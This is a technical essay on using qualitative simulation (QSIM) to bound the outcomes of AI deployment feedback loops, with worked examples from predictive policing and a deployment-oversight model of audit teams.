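# Using qualitative simulation to bound the outcomes of AI deployment feedback loops

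## AI deployment feedback loops and the problem of unknown parameters

Qualitative simulation works out how a system could behave when the numerical values of its parameters are unknown. The modeller states which quantities raise or lower which others, and a program derives every course of events that fits those statements. This makes it a natural candidate for studying AI systems that change society and then respond to the change, because the strengths of those effects are usually unknown at deployment. It is less clear whether the method can put trustworthy limits on the outcomes, and limits that hold for every possible strength may be too wide to be useful.

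Predictive policing is an example of an AI deployment feedback loop. Software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will occur, and a police department sends patrols to those places. Officers record the crimes they come across, so the new records depend on where the patrols went, and the software uses those records to make its next forecast. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) traces the approach to the late 2000s, when William Bratton led the Los Angeles police, and rates its results since then as mixed.

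### The patrol loop

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this process as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two regions, A and B. The urn holds a ball for every past record, red for A and black for B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the officer goes, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. The model's assumption that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they look is favourable to the software.

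Even so, the patrol shares fail to match the crime rates. If the two regions have equal crime rates, the shares settle at a random level instead of evening out, and the odds of each level depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100%. A region without an officer produces no records, so the software cannot distinguish it from a region without crime.

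Ensign and colleagues got the same result when they ran the urn on estimated drug-use figures for two Oakland neighbourhoods. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have put 56.7% of the force in the neighbourhood with more crime, but the urn moved towards putting all of it there. They corrected this by discarding records in proportion to patrols, so a region that gets 90% of the visits loses 90% of its records. With that filter, the simulated shares approached the true crime rates.

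A feedback loop is a chain of effects in which a change in one quantity passes through others and comes back to the first. The loop is reinforcing if it amplifies the change and balancing if it counteracts it. The patrol loop is reinforcing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a balancing loop, in which a navigation app recommends the fastest road, drivers follow the advice, and the road fills up until it is no longer the fastest.

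The usual way to write such a loop down is an ordinary differential equation, which gives the rate at which a quantity is changing at each moment in terms of the current state of the system. Suppose the police software keeps *N* records and throws out an old one at random whenever a new one arrives. Write *x* for the share of patrols that go to B, and *a* and *b* for the chance that a visit to A or to B turns up a crime. Averaged over the luck of the draw, the urn then obeys

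$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{(b-a)\,x(1-x)}{N}$$

The left side is the rate at which the variable *x* changes per day. The letters *a*, *b* and *N* are parameters, numbers that describe the setting and stay fixed as *x* changes. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is largest when the regions share the patrols equally and falls to zero when one region has them all, so *x* stops changing there.

The end state depends only on which of *a* and *b* is larger. If *b* is larger and B gets any patrols initially, *x* climbs towards 1 whatever the three numbers are, though they determine how fast. Starting from an even split, with rates of 10% and 11% and a thousand records, B takes about 600 years to reach nine tenths of the patrols. With rates of 10% and 20% and a hundred records, it takes six years. Someone who knew only which region had more crime could therefore predict the end state, but not whether the system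 would get close to it within a lifetime.

Few loops are this obliging. Police also get reports from residents, which do not depend on where the patrols are, and Ensign and colleagues derived the end state for a mixture of both sources. Put 10% and 11% into their formula with equal weight on each source, and B ends with 53.6% of the patrols against 52.4% of the crime. With no weight on residents' reports it ends with all of them. Now the answer turns on a number. (The formula may also flatter the real software. When they simulated PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, it seemed to stay prone to runaway even with many residents' reports in the data.)

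### Where a loop enters a decision system

Arrest records are only one way a decision can feed back into the system that made it. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the loops by what the decision alters.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system next | People whose accent a voice assistant handles badly stop using it |
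| Individual | What a person is actually like | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | What the system can measure about a person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result the system was trying to predict | A forecast of default brings a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier |
| Machine-learning model | The data for later training | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans |

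The patrol loop belongs in the last row. Several loops can run at once, and lending can have all five. Some also have a strategic version, which Pagan and colleagues call adversarial. For example, an applicant can open extra credit lines to look more creditworthy without becoming any more able to repay.

Feedback loops can be harmful or helpful. In one simulation of a recommender system, a sampling loop cut one group of users from 504 to 89 out of a thousand. A feature loop, however, removed a bias because each round of recommendations produced new and accurate evidence of what people liked.

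Labeling a loop "reinforcing" or "balancing" also doesn't settle how the system will behave. A reinforcing loop is sure to be unstable only in a linear system, where effects stay proportional to their causes. In a nonlinear system, something may saturate and stop the loop, as the patrol share stops at 1. A balancing loop can also fail to settle. If the navigation app worked from hour-old traffic data, it could keep sending drivers back and forth between two roads. Pagan and colleagues add that the same system can be reinforcing under some operating conditions and balancing under others. They prefer to ask whether the whole system converges, and to what.

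### Why the strengths are seldom known beforehand

An ordinary simulation of an AI deployment feedback loop needs parameters, and the most important ones describe how people will react to a system they have not yet met. Kehrenberg and colleagues surveyed the research on predictions that change what they predict. Central to this research is the distribution map, a function that takes a deployed model and returns the population the model will then face. In principle, researchers could measure it by deploying many models and recording what happens, but Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so. The measurements would cover only the models tried, and collecting them could be very expensive or unethical. It could also be slow, since traffic adjusts to a new app within hours but loan applicants may take years to learn what a new scoring model rewards. Researchers mostly assume how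 people will react and run simulations based on that assumption.

The strength of a loop can also depend on users' habits, which no test of the software reveals. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) studies systems that train on data containing their own earlier predictions. The loop becomes reinforcing when people use the predictions heavily and follow them closely. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), testing before deployment can catch some classes of failure but cannot anticipate behaviour in complex social settings. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) extends this concern to systems that meet their specification perfectly, because society has its own tipping points. Loops that run through public trust or regulation are presumably even harder to measure.

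Predictive policing shows how much a feedback loop's outcome depends on local parameter values. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites findings that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of the same kind of forecasting using Baltimore's crime records, and in some settings the loop drew patrols towards White neighbourhoods instead. They also found that PredPol was fairer on average than the older practice of sending officers to recent hot spots, though its bias built up faster. These results also depend on the simulation's parameters. The researchers assumed that a single officer has a 0.5 chance of detecting a nearby crime, and they used national survey figures to set the chance that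 a resident reports one at 0.4.

### Sampling the parameters

One response to unknown parameters is to try many values. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. The developer lists the design choices they control, such as the type of model or the threshold for approving a loan, and the features of the environment they cannot control, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. They give each a short list of possible values, and one value from every list makes a configuration. The tool simulates each configuration repeatedly with fresh random events, measures how unfair the system becomes over time, and uses regression to rank the parameters by their influence. When there are too many configurations, it picks a subset in which every pair of values from different lists occurs together at least once.

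The predictive policing experiment varied three environmental parameters, which gave 105 configurations and 2,304 simulated histories. Average unfairness, measured by how unevenly the districts received predicted hot spots, rose from 0.739% at the start to 21.522% at the end. The share of crime that police discover outside the hot spots accounted for 69% of the variation between configurations, and the share discovered inside them for about 5%, so the first share is the more useful one for a police department to measure. A subset of 35 configurations gave the same ranking in a third of the computing time.

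She and colleagues aim to find out which factors matter. They do not claim to bound the outcomes, and such a study does not give a bound. The tool stops repeating a configuration once the *average* unfairness is stable, which took about 22 histories per configuration in the policing case. An event that occurs in 1% of histories has an 80% chance of not appearing in any of the 22.

Missing a region of parameters is a separate problem, and a very small model is enough to produce it. Let *x* be the number of wrong entries in the data on which some system trains. Wrong entries lead to wrong predictions, which breed new wrong entries at a rate *g* per month, while staff correct them at a rate *c*:

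$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (g-c)\,x$$

Suppose the experts put *g* somewhere between 0 and 1 and *c* somewhere between 0.9 and 1.9. In almost all of those ranges, *c* exceeds *g* and the errors die out. The errors grow in one corner, where *g* is above 0.9 and *c* is below *g*, and at the tip of that corner they double every seven months. The corner covers half a per cent of the possibilities, so 105 random draws will miss it 59% of the time, and it takes about 600 draws to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. More parameters make this worse. If a bad outcome requires each of six parameters to lie in one particular tenth of its range, only one random draw in a million will produce it on average.

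An evenly spaced grid that included the end points would catch this corner, but it can miss a strip between its lines. The *FairSense* grid for discovery outside the hot spots runs from 0.2 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. It would miss a problem that occurs only between 0.21 and 0.24, even though those values make up a tenth of the range.

### Outcome envelopes

The other response is to look for a set that provably contains every outcome. For the wrong entries, the ranges of *g* and *c* overlap, so *g* − *c* can be negative, zero or positive, and the errors can die out, stay level or grow. No simulation is needed to see that growth is possible. Qualitative simulation produces the same kind of list for models too complicated to work out by inspection, and a theorem backs the claim that the list omits no outcome. However, the list doesn't show how likely each outcome is. It includes both growth and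 decay without indicating that growth requires an unlucky combination of *g* and *c*, so a decision-maker who wants to know how worried to be still needs numbers from another source.

An outcome envelope is a set of possible courses and end states meant to contain whatever the real system does, given the model's assumptions. An envelope is useful only if it excludes some outcome, preferably one that a person deciding about deployment had feared or hoped for. For example, "B's share of the patrols will lie between 0% and 100%" is always true but useless, because it excludes no possible share.

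In the patrol loop with residents' reports, suppose nobody knows how much weight the software gives to those reports, and the only thing known about crime is that B has more of it. The formula of Ensign and colleagues then implies that B's final share of the patrols is between its share of the crime and 100%. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the range is 52.4% to 100%. This range is wide, but it rules out B ending up with a smaller share of the patrols than of the crime, whatever the weight.

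It does so only if officers and residents record crime at its true rate. If the residents of B seldom call the police, B can still end up with too few officers. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts that reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate.

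## Writing a feedback loop with signs and orderings only

Qualitative simulation grew out of attempts to make computers reason about physical things as people do, without numbers. Forbus (1984), in *Qualitative Process Theory*, gives the example of water heated in a sealed container. People can work out that the water may boil and the container may burst without knowing any temperature or pressure. Forbus described such situations as processes, like heat flow and boiling, which usually start or stop when one quantity overtakes another. Brown and de Kleer (1984), in *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*, instead wrote equations between signs, which they called confluences. For example, the flow through a valve rises with the pressure across it and with the size of its opening, so if the opening widens while the flow stays the same, the pressure must be falling. De Kleer (1993), in *A view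 on qualitative physics*, later counted his and Brown's longer paper on confluences among the first in what had become a large field.

*Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers, 1986) tied these ideas to ordinary differential equations and presented an algorithm called QSIM. *Qualitative simulation and related approaches for the analysis of dynamic systems* (De Jong, 2004) reports that QSIM became the most widely used of the three approaches. Its explicit link to ordinary differential equations let researchers borrow results from mathematics and prove theorems about its output. The notation below comes from a later encyclopedia article, also titled *Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers, 2001).

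### Variables and landmarks

A qualitative differential equation (QDE) consists of variables and constraints that link them. Each variable is a quantity that changes smoothly over time. The modeller gives it a quantity space, an ordered list of landmarks. A landmark is a value that matters, even if nobody knows its number. Zero is always a landmark, and the list can end in plus or minus infinity.

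The qualitative value of a variable consists of its position, either at a landmark or between two neighbouring ones, and its direction, which is rising, steady or falling. In an example from Kuipers, the temperature of some water is between 32°F and 212°F and rising. A qualitative state gives the qualitative value of every variable at once.

Landmarks should mark points where something changes. Forbus objected to labels like "tall" and "very tall" because nothing in particular happens at the border between them. If a pan of water is estimated to be at 70 to 80°F, stretching the range to 85°F doesn't change what the water might be doing, but stretching it to 220°F does, because the water might then be boiling. By the same reasoning, "high adoption" is a poor landmark for an AI system, but the point at which everyone who could use the system already does is a good one, because growth has to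 stop there.

### Seven constraints

*Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation* (Yılmaz and Say, 2006) lists seven basic types of constraint in QSIM. The examples here come from the patrol loop and the navigation app.

| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (add x y z) | *x* + *y* = *z* | The patrols in region A plus those in region B make up the whole force |
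| (mult x y z) | *x* × *y* = *z* | Visits per day times the chance that a visit turns up a crime gives crimes found per day |
| (minus x y) | *y* = −*x* | Whatever share of the patrols B gains, A loses |
| (d/dt x y) | *y* is the rate of change of *x* | *x* is B's share of the patrols and *y* is its daily change |
| (constant x) | *x* never changes | The number of records that the software keeps |
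| (M+ x y) | *y* is an increasing function of *x* | Travel time on a road rises with traffic |
| (M- x y) | *y* is a decreasing function of *x* | Speed on a road falls with traffic |

Each constraint holds a single operation, so the modeller has to name the parts of a longer equation. In the patrol equation, the rate of change of *x* was (*b* − *a*)*x*(1 − *x*)/*N*. To turn it into a QDE, the modeller defines *y* as A's share, with *x* + *y* constant, and *z* as the product of *x* and *y*. The rate is then *kz*, where the constant *k* combines the two crime rates and the number of records. If B has more crime, *k* is positive, which is all the modeller has to state about it.

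The method departs most from ordinary mathematics in its use of M+ and M-, which stand for functions that nobody has written down. Kuipers requires the function behind an M+ to be smooth and have a positive slope everywhere, except possibly at the ends of its range. The two quantities it relates therefore always rise, hold steady and fall together.

M+ is a stronger claim than the earlier approaches made. A confluence between two quantities only requires their changes to have the same sign. Forbus's qualitative proportionality means that one quantity rises with another if all else stays equal, so other quantities may also affect the first. For example, the level of water in a cup is qualitatively proportional to the amount whether the level equals the amount, its square, or the amount times the temperature. M+ rules out the last of these unless the temperature is fixed, because it makes the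 level depend only on the amount. The proof that QSIM misses no real behaviour relies on this stronger definition.

### The deployment–oversight model

Suppose a company sells an AI system to city agencies. Deployment, *D*, is the number of agencies using it. *D* runs from 0, where every agency has withdrawn the system, to a saturation landmark, SAT, where every agency that could use it does. Oversight, *R*, is the number of teams auditing those agencies.

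Demand for the system would add agencies at a constant rate *G* if nobody intervened. Audit teams block or reverse deployments at a rate *p*(*R*), which rises with the number of teams. Incidents become more common as deployment grows, and governments respond by setting up new teams at a rate *q*(*D*). Oversight also lapses, as budgets run out and staff leave, at a rate *s*(*R*) that is higher when there are more teams to lose. This gives two equations:

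$$\frac{dD}{dt} = G - p(R), \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = q(D) - s(R)$$

So far the modeller claims only that *p*, *q* and *s* are increasing and equal zero at zero. The loop is balancing because more deployment leads to more oversight, which pushes deployment down. Writing the claim down does not show that real institutions behave this way.

To make a QDE of this, let *P*, *Q* and *S* stand for the current values of *p*(*R*), *q*(*D*) and *s*(*R*), and let netD and netR stand for the two rates of change. The first equation then becomes netD + *P* = *G*, and the second becomes netR + *S* = *Q*. De Jong breaks up the equation for a water tank in the same way, with inflow in the place of *G* and outflow in the place of *P*. In QSIM style, the whole model looks like this:

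```
(define-QDE deployment-oversight
  (quantity-spaces
    (D     (0 SAT))
    (R     (0 HOLD inf))
    (G     (0 g1 inf))
    (P     (0 p1 inf))
    (Q     (0 inf))
    (S     (0 inf))
    (netD  (minf 0 inf))
    (netR  (minf 0 inf)))
  (constraints
    ((M+ R P)       (0 0) (HOLD p1))
    ((M+ D Q)       (0 0))
    ((M+ R S)       (0 0))
    ((add netD P G) (0 p1 g1))
    ((add netR S Q))
    ((d/dt D netD))
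    ((d/dt R netR))
    ((constant G)))
  (transitions
    ((D (SAT inc)) -> t)
    ((D (0 dec))   -> t)))
```

"inf" and "minf" mean plus and minus infinity. The landmark g1 is the fixed level that the starting state assigns to *G*.

The last two lines end the simulation when deployment reaches SAT while still rising, or 0 while still falling. Without them, the first equation would take *D* past the number of agencies that exist if *G* still exceeded *P* at saturation, and below zero if *P* still exceeded *G* at zero. To simulate what happens after saturation, a modeller could add a second set of constraints that keeps *D* at SAT while oversight continues to change.

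### Corresponding values

The brackets after some of the constraints contain corresponding values, which are landmark values that occur together. Forbus gives the example of an elastic band, which exerts no force at its rest length. Given that pair of values, a program can conclude that a band longer than its rest length is pulling. Without the pair, it could conclude only that the force grows with the length.

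The (0 0) pairs in the deployment–oversight model are of this kind. Without audit teams there is no restraint, and without deployment there are no incidents to respond to. The pair for lapsing also prevents the number of teams from falling below zero, which could happen if *s* were positive when *R* is zero.

The pair (HOLD p1) makes a stronger assumption. HOLD is the number of audit teams that would block exactly as many deployments as demand adds, so that deployment stays level. The bracket after the first "add" sets p1 equal to g1. The pair assumes that such a number exists, which isn't guaranteed, because restraint could grow with every team and still level off below p1.

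Suppose demand adds two agencies a month and *p*(*R*) = 1.5*R*/(*R* + 1), perhaps because a court has to approve every suspension and can hear a limited number of cases. Each new team adds some restraint, but the total never reaches 1.5, so deployment grows by more than half an agency a month however many teams there are. If 100 agencies could use the system, all of them will have it within 17 years. The signs alone therefore don't imply that oversight must grow until it halts deployment.

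The pair is an assumption about the world that rules out the case, so it needs as much defence as any of the signs. A modeller who isn't confident in it should leave it out and accept the extra outcome.

In the models of a water tank and of two connected tanks, Kuipers uses the pair (inf inf) instead, which makes the function grow without limit. That would also guarantee a HOLD here, but it would exclude functions that level off above *G*. For example, with *p*(*R*) = 3*R*/(*R* + 1), restraint levels off at 3, but two teams still offset a demand of 2. The finite pair allows this function and excludes only those that never reach *G*.

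No pair in the list connects *q* with *s*, so the constraints don't determine whether the response to incidents at full deployment would be strong enough to keep HOLD teams in existence despite lapsing. A simulation therefore has to follow both possibilities.

### One QDE, many equations

Kuipers proved that when someone breaks up an ordinary differential equation in this way, every solution of the equation also satisfies the resulting constraints. (The theorem covers smooth solutions and equations built from basic arithmetic and functions whose slope is never zero.) The reverse doesn't hold, because many different functions turn into the same M+. Here are three versions of the deployment–oversight model with *G* = 2 agencies a month and SAT = 100 agencies:

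| Version | Restraint *p*(*R*) | Response *q*(*D*) | Lapsing *s*(*R*) | HOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5*R* | 0.04*D* | 0.1*R* | 4 teams |
| Saturating | 3*R*/(*R* + 1) | 4*D*/(*D* + 50) | *R*/(*R* + 5) | 2 teams |
| Steep | 2*R*³ | *D*²/1000 | e^*R* − 1 | 1 team |

In the linear version, each audit team is as effective as the one before. In the saturating version, the first few teams have most of the effect, and in the steep version a small team achieves little until it grows. The slopes of *R*³ and *D*² are zero at the start of their ranges, which the definition of M+ allows. All three versions match the same QDE, and so do the other 24 combinations of their columns.

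Some of the equations that match the QDE also imply different limits on what oversight can achieve. In the linear version, four teams lose 0.4 teams a month to lapsing, and full deployment brings in 4 new teams a month, more than enough to replace them. If *q*(*D*) is 0.002*D* instead, which fits the constraints just as well, full deployment brings in only 0.2 teams a month, so the number of teams cannot stay at four.

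The QDE excludes some plausible responses. If governments began to act only after a scandal, *q* would be flat at first, which M+ does not permit. Kuipers sketches a further constraint, S+, for functions that are flat outside some interval, and shows how to split a function at its turning point if it rises and then falls. A given number of teams might also become less effective when it has more agencies to watch. Restraint would then depend on *D* as well as *R*. De Jong describes two-input constraints that can express this, with restraint rising in one input and falling in the other.

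### Translating a causal loop diagram

Publications often show feedback loops as causal loop diagrams, in which arrows connect variables. *Empowering Systemic Design with Causal Loop Diagrams Formalization and Analytics* (Bernasconi, Ceri and colleagues, 2025) defines an arrow as positive if growth in the first variable causes growth in the second, and negative if it causes a reduction. A loop with an odd number of negative arrows is balancing, and any other loop is reinforcing. A diagram of deployment and oversight would have a positive arrow from deployment to oversight and a negative arrow back, so the loop is balancing, in agreement with the equations.

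However, the diagram contains much less information than the QDE. Richardson points out in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* that a plus arrow can mean either that one variable adds to another or that the two move in the same direction. In his simple epidemic example, which has no recovery, the infection rate adds to the number of sick people. When the rate falls, the number of sick people keeps growing, only more slowly, so the two don't move in the same direction.

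The minus arrow from oversight to deployment has the same problem. If the number of audit teams is falling from its peak but is still above HOLD, deployment keeps falling too. According to Richardson, every complete loop must have at least one arrow of the adding or subtracting kind, because every loop contains something that accumulates. Forbus similarly observed that every feedback loop in a physical system includes a link to a rate of change.

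The choice between level and rate can alter what the loop can do, even though the same two arrows fit both models. Suppose oversight sets the *level* of deployment, as it might if every agency needed a licence that auditors could revoke at once. The constraint would be (M- R D), and *D* would no longer need a rate equation. More teams would then immediately mean less deployment, hence fewer new teams and more lapsing, so the rate of change of *R* falls steadily as *R* rises. In this model *R* moves towards its resting point and can never overshoot it. In the baseline model, oversight acts on the *rate*, so deployment continues to grow until *R* reaches HOLD. If new teams are still arriving faster than old ones lapse at that moment, *R* goes past HOLD and deployment starts to fall.

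Binder, Vox and colleagues, in *Developing System Dynamics Models from Causal Loop Diagrams*, conclude that software cannot make these choices, because they depend on knowledge of the system. They suggest that the modeller ask whether a quantity could still be measured if time stopped. The number of agencies using the system and the number of audit teams both could, so both accumulate. They also suggest asking whether a sudden jump in one quantity would make the other jump too. A sudden rise in deployment wouldn't create audit teams overnight, so the plus arrow has to act on the rate at which teams form.

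Smith (2000), in *First Steps in Formalising Qualitative Systems Dynamics*, built this distinction into a program that derives QDEs from diagrams. The modeller first marks each arrow as acting on a rate or a level. If an arrow also has a delay, the program replaces it with an extra variable that fills and drains. If audits took a year to affect deployment, the model would need a third accumulating quantity for the audits still in progress.

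A modeller also has to decide over what range each effect holds. An arrow from deployment to oversight might represent a belief that the public demands more auditing as incidents multiply, but people could get used to incidents, and the response could fade at high levels of deployment. A modeller can leave this unsettled in a diagram, but writing M+ asserts that the response never fades. To avoid asserting that, the modeller can divide the range and give each part its own constraint. Brown and de Kleer had to do this even for their valve, which behaves differently when it is completely open or completely closed.

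Arrows missing from the diagram also affect the possible outcomes. The two-arrow diagram omits lapsing, and under the definition that Binder and colleagues use, a variable cannot have an arrow to itself, so lapsing would need a separate entry. Kuipers notes that a model excludes anything not explicitly included in it. If a modeller copied only the two arrows, audit teams would form at the rate *q*(*D*) and never disband. Once their number passed HOLD, it would stay above it, and deployment would fall to zero. Starting from any positive level of deployment, that model can end only in saturation or complete withdrawal, whereas with lapsing included, deployment can also settle in between.

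## Generating every possible behaviour, step by step

QSIM takes one qualitative state, works out every state that could come next, and then does the same for each of those. This produces a tree in which every path from the root is a possible behaviour. *The Limits of Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers, 1985) presented the algorithm a year before the journal article. In a later retrospective, Kuipers credits the design to a research assistant, Christopher Eliot, who suggested proposing every transition and then filtering out the inconsistent combinations, so that no real behaviour is lost.

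### One cycle of the algorithm

Kuipers breaks each cycle into four steps:

1. For each variable, list every next value it could reach by changing smoothly.
2. For each constraint, combine the listed values of its variables and delete the combinations that violate it.
3. Compare constraints that share a variable. If a combination under one constraint gives the shared variable a value that no longer appears under the other, delete that combination.
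4. Assemble what remains into complete states, with one value for every variable, and add each state to the tree.

Kuipers illustrates this with a ball thrown straight up. Its height is rising, its velocity is positive and falling, and its acceleration is constant and negative. In step 1, acceleration has one possible next value. Height has two, because the ball can keep rising or stop at a height that has no name yet. Velocity has four, because it can stay positive and keep falling, level off at a positive value, reach zero while still falling, or reach zero and level off there.

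Height and velocity therefore make eight pairs. Velocity is the rate of change of height, so in step 2 QSIM deletes the four pairs in which the ball rises while its velocity is zero or stops while its velocity is positive. Acceleration, the rate of change of velocity, is negative, so QSIM also deletes every velocity–acceleration pair in which velocity levels off. In step 3, QSIM deletes the two remaining height–velocity pairs in which velocity levels off.

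Two complete states survive. QSIM drops the one in which nothing has changed, because the current state already covers it. In the other, the ball stops rising when its velocity reaches zero. QSIM names this height and adds it to the landmarks so that it can compare later heights with it.

Filtering before assembling saves a lot of work. When deployment and oversight are both rising in the deployment–oversight model, seven of the eight variables have four possible next values each, and the constant *G* has one. That makes 16,384 complete combinations, but QSIM lists only 29 separate values in step 1 and can then rule out many combinations at once.

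According to De Jong, a branch ends when every variable is steady, the system leaves the range in which the model applies, a state exactly repeats an earlier one, or time reaches infinity. The last condition covers quantities that approach a level ever more slowly, which QSIM treats as reaching that level at infinite time.

### The successor rules

For step 1, QSIM looks up each variable in a fixed table. QSIM divides time into time points, when some variable's qualitative value changes, and the intervals between them, when all qualitative values stay the same. The table has one set of rules for moving from a time point into an interval and another for moving from an interval to the next time point.

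| Move | Current value | Possible next values |
|---|---|---|
| Time point to interval | At a landmark, steady | Still there and steady; above it and rising; below it and falling |
| | At a landmark, rising | Above it and rising |
| | At a landmark, falling | Below it and falling |
| | Between landmarks, rising or falling | The same |
| Interval to time point | At a landmark, steady | The same |
| | Between landmarks, rising | At the upper landmark and steady; at the upper landmark and still rising; still between them and rising; steady at a new landmark between them |
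| | Between landmarks, falling | At the lower landmark and steady; at the lower landmark and still falling; still between them and falling; steady at a new landmark between them |

The rules follow from two theorems of elementary calculus. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous quantity cannot get from one value to another without passing through every value in between. By the mean value theorem, the average rate of change of a smooth quantity over a period equals its rate at some moment in that period.

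Take a variable *f* that is at a landmark *L* and rising at time *t*₁. Its rate of change *f*′ is positive and continuous, so it stays positive for at least a short time afterwards. By the intermediate value theorem, *f*′ cannot become negative later without first being zero, and that moment would be a new time point. So *f*′ is positive throughout the interval. For any moment *t* in the interval, the mean value theorem then supplies an earlier moment *c*, also after *t*₁, for which

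$$f(t) - L = f'(c)\,(t - t_1) > 0$$

This puts *f* above *L*. *f* must also be below the next landmark up, because reaching that landmark would be another time point. The only possible next value is therefore "above *L* and rising".

When an interval ends in which *f* has been rising between two landmarks, *L* and *U*, *f* is either at *U* or still between the two. It cannot be above *U*, because it would have had to equal *U* earlier, and the interval would have ended then. It cannot be back at *L*, because by the mean value theorem a quantity with a positive rate of change ends up higher than it was. The rate of change is now positive or zero, because it was positive during the interval and a continuous rate cannot jump from positive to negative. Combining the two possible positions with the two possible directions gives the four options in the table.

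The same rule applies in reverse to falling quantities, so a positive quantity can reach zero while falling or levelling off, but never while rising. The simulation below depends on this.

Researchers are still developing this kind of simulation. *Abstract Simulation of Reaction Networks* (2026) derives a new successor rule from the signs of quantities and of their rates of change, and proves that the rule captures all the causal next transitions. *MechReasoner* (2026) uses a qualitative simulator to generate reasoning problems about mechanisms, and checks the simulator against 72 numerical runs of 18 electrical, mechanical and thermal mechanisms.

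### From launch to the first turning point

Suppose the company launches its system when no agency uses it and no audit team exists, so *D* and *R* are both zero. Deployment rises at the full rate *G* because nothing restrains it. Oversight is steady for the moment, since there are no incidents to respond to and no teams to lose.

The table allows a steady variable at a landmark to fall, stay there or rise. Oversight cannot fall, because zero is the bottom of its range. It cannot stay at zero either, because new teams start to form as soon as a few agencies use the system, and there are no existing teams to lapse. It must therefore rise. Both quantities are now above zero and rising, with *R* still below HOLD, the number of teams that would keep deployment level.

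When this interval ends, deployment and oversight have four options each, which makes 16 pairs. (Infinite values don't arise, since a limited number of agencies can create teams only at a limited rate.)

| | *R* reaches HOLD and is steady | *R* reaches HOLD, still rising | *R* still below HOLD, rising | *R* steady below HOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***D* reaches SAT and is steady** | Settles exactly at saturation | Peaks exactly at saturation | No: *D* would be rising | No: *D* would be rising |
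| ***D* reaches SAT, still rising** | No: *D* would be steady | No: *D* would be steady | Saturation | No: *R* would be rising |
| ***D* still below SAT, rising** | No: *D* would be steady | No: *D* would be steady | Nothing has changed | No: *R* would be rising |
| ***D* steady below SAT** | Settles below saturation | Peaks below saturation | No: *D* would be rising | No: *D* would be rising |

Eight pairs fail because deployment is steady with exactly HOLD teams and rising with fewer. Another two fail because oversight would stop rising while deployment was still rising, which is impossible for reasons explained below. QSIM also drops the pair in which nothing has changed, leaving five.

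Two of the five behaviours require a coincidence, since deployment has to stop exactly at SAT. QSIM lists them anyway because nothing in the model excludes them. Similarly, in De Jong's example of a tank filling with water, the water can stop rising exactly at the brim.

The full QSIM program would produce many more states here than the grid suggests. While both quantities rise, more teams form each month but more also lapse, so the signs don't determine whether the growth of oversight is speeding up or slowing down. QSIM treats every switch between the two as a new state and can keep producing such states forever. Clancy and Kuipers (1997), in *Static and dynamic abstraction solves the problem of chatter in qualitative simulation*, call this chatter. Their program merges states that differ only in this way, without changing the behaviour of the other variables. The simulation by hand also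 merges them.

### Why deployment has to turn first

The claim that oversight cannot stop rising while deployment rises needs a proof. The model's second equation is *R*′ = *q*(*D*) − *s*(*R*), where *R*′ is the rate of change of oversight. Differentiating it once more gives

$$R'' = q'(D)\,D' - s'(R)\,R'$$

Here *q*′ and *s*′ are the slopes of the response and lapsing functions. If *R*′ is zero at some moment, the last term vanishes and *R*″ = *q*′(*D*)*D*′. The slope *q*′ is positive because *q* is an M+ function, and *D*′ is positive because deployment is still rising. So *R*″ is positive and *R*′ is increasing as it passes through zero. *R*′ must therefore have been negative just before that moment, which means oversight was falling. But oversight has been rising since launch, so *R*′ cannot have fallen to zero.

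In words, the argument is that the growth of oversight can slow while deployment rises, but it cannot stop. For it to stop, lapsing would have to catch up with the arrival of new teams. At that moment the number of teams would be level, so the rate of lapsing would be level too, while rising deployment would still be speeding up arrivals. A moment earlier, arrivals would have been slower and lapsing about the same, so oversight would have been shrinking, which contradicts the assumption that it was growing.

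QSIM doesn't need second derivatives to rule out a steady *R* while *D* is rising. In that state, lapsing would be steady and the arrival of new teams would be rising, so their difference, netR, would be rising too. A steady *R* also means that netR is zero. But netR has been positive since just after launch, and the successor rules don't allow a positive quantity to reach zero while rising.

Deployment faces no such obstacle. Its equation is *D*′ = *G* − *p*(*R*), and differentiating gives

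$$D'' = -p'(R)\,R'$$

While oversight rises, *D*″ is negative, so the growth of deployment keeps slowing and can reach zero. If growth reaches zero at a definite moment, the number of teams at that moment is exactly HOLD and still rising. Oversight then goes above HOLD, and deployment starts to fall.

The two second derivatives settle the other three combinations in the same way. A positive rate of change can reach zero only if its slope at that point is negative or zero, and a negative one only if its slope there is positive or zero.

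| Phase | If *D*′ were zero | If *R*′ were zero | What can turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | *D*″ < 0, so *D*′ can fall to zero | *R*″ > 0, so *R*′ cannot fall to zero | Deployment |
| Deployment falls, oversight rises | *D*″ < 0, so *D*′ cannot rise to zero | *R*″ < 0, so *R*′ can fall to zero | Oversight |
| Both fall | *D*″ > 0, so *D*′ can rise to zero | *R*″ < 0, so *R*′ cannot rise to zero | Deployment |
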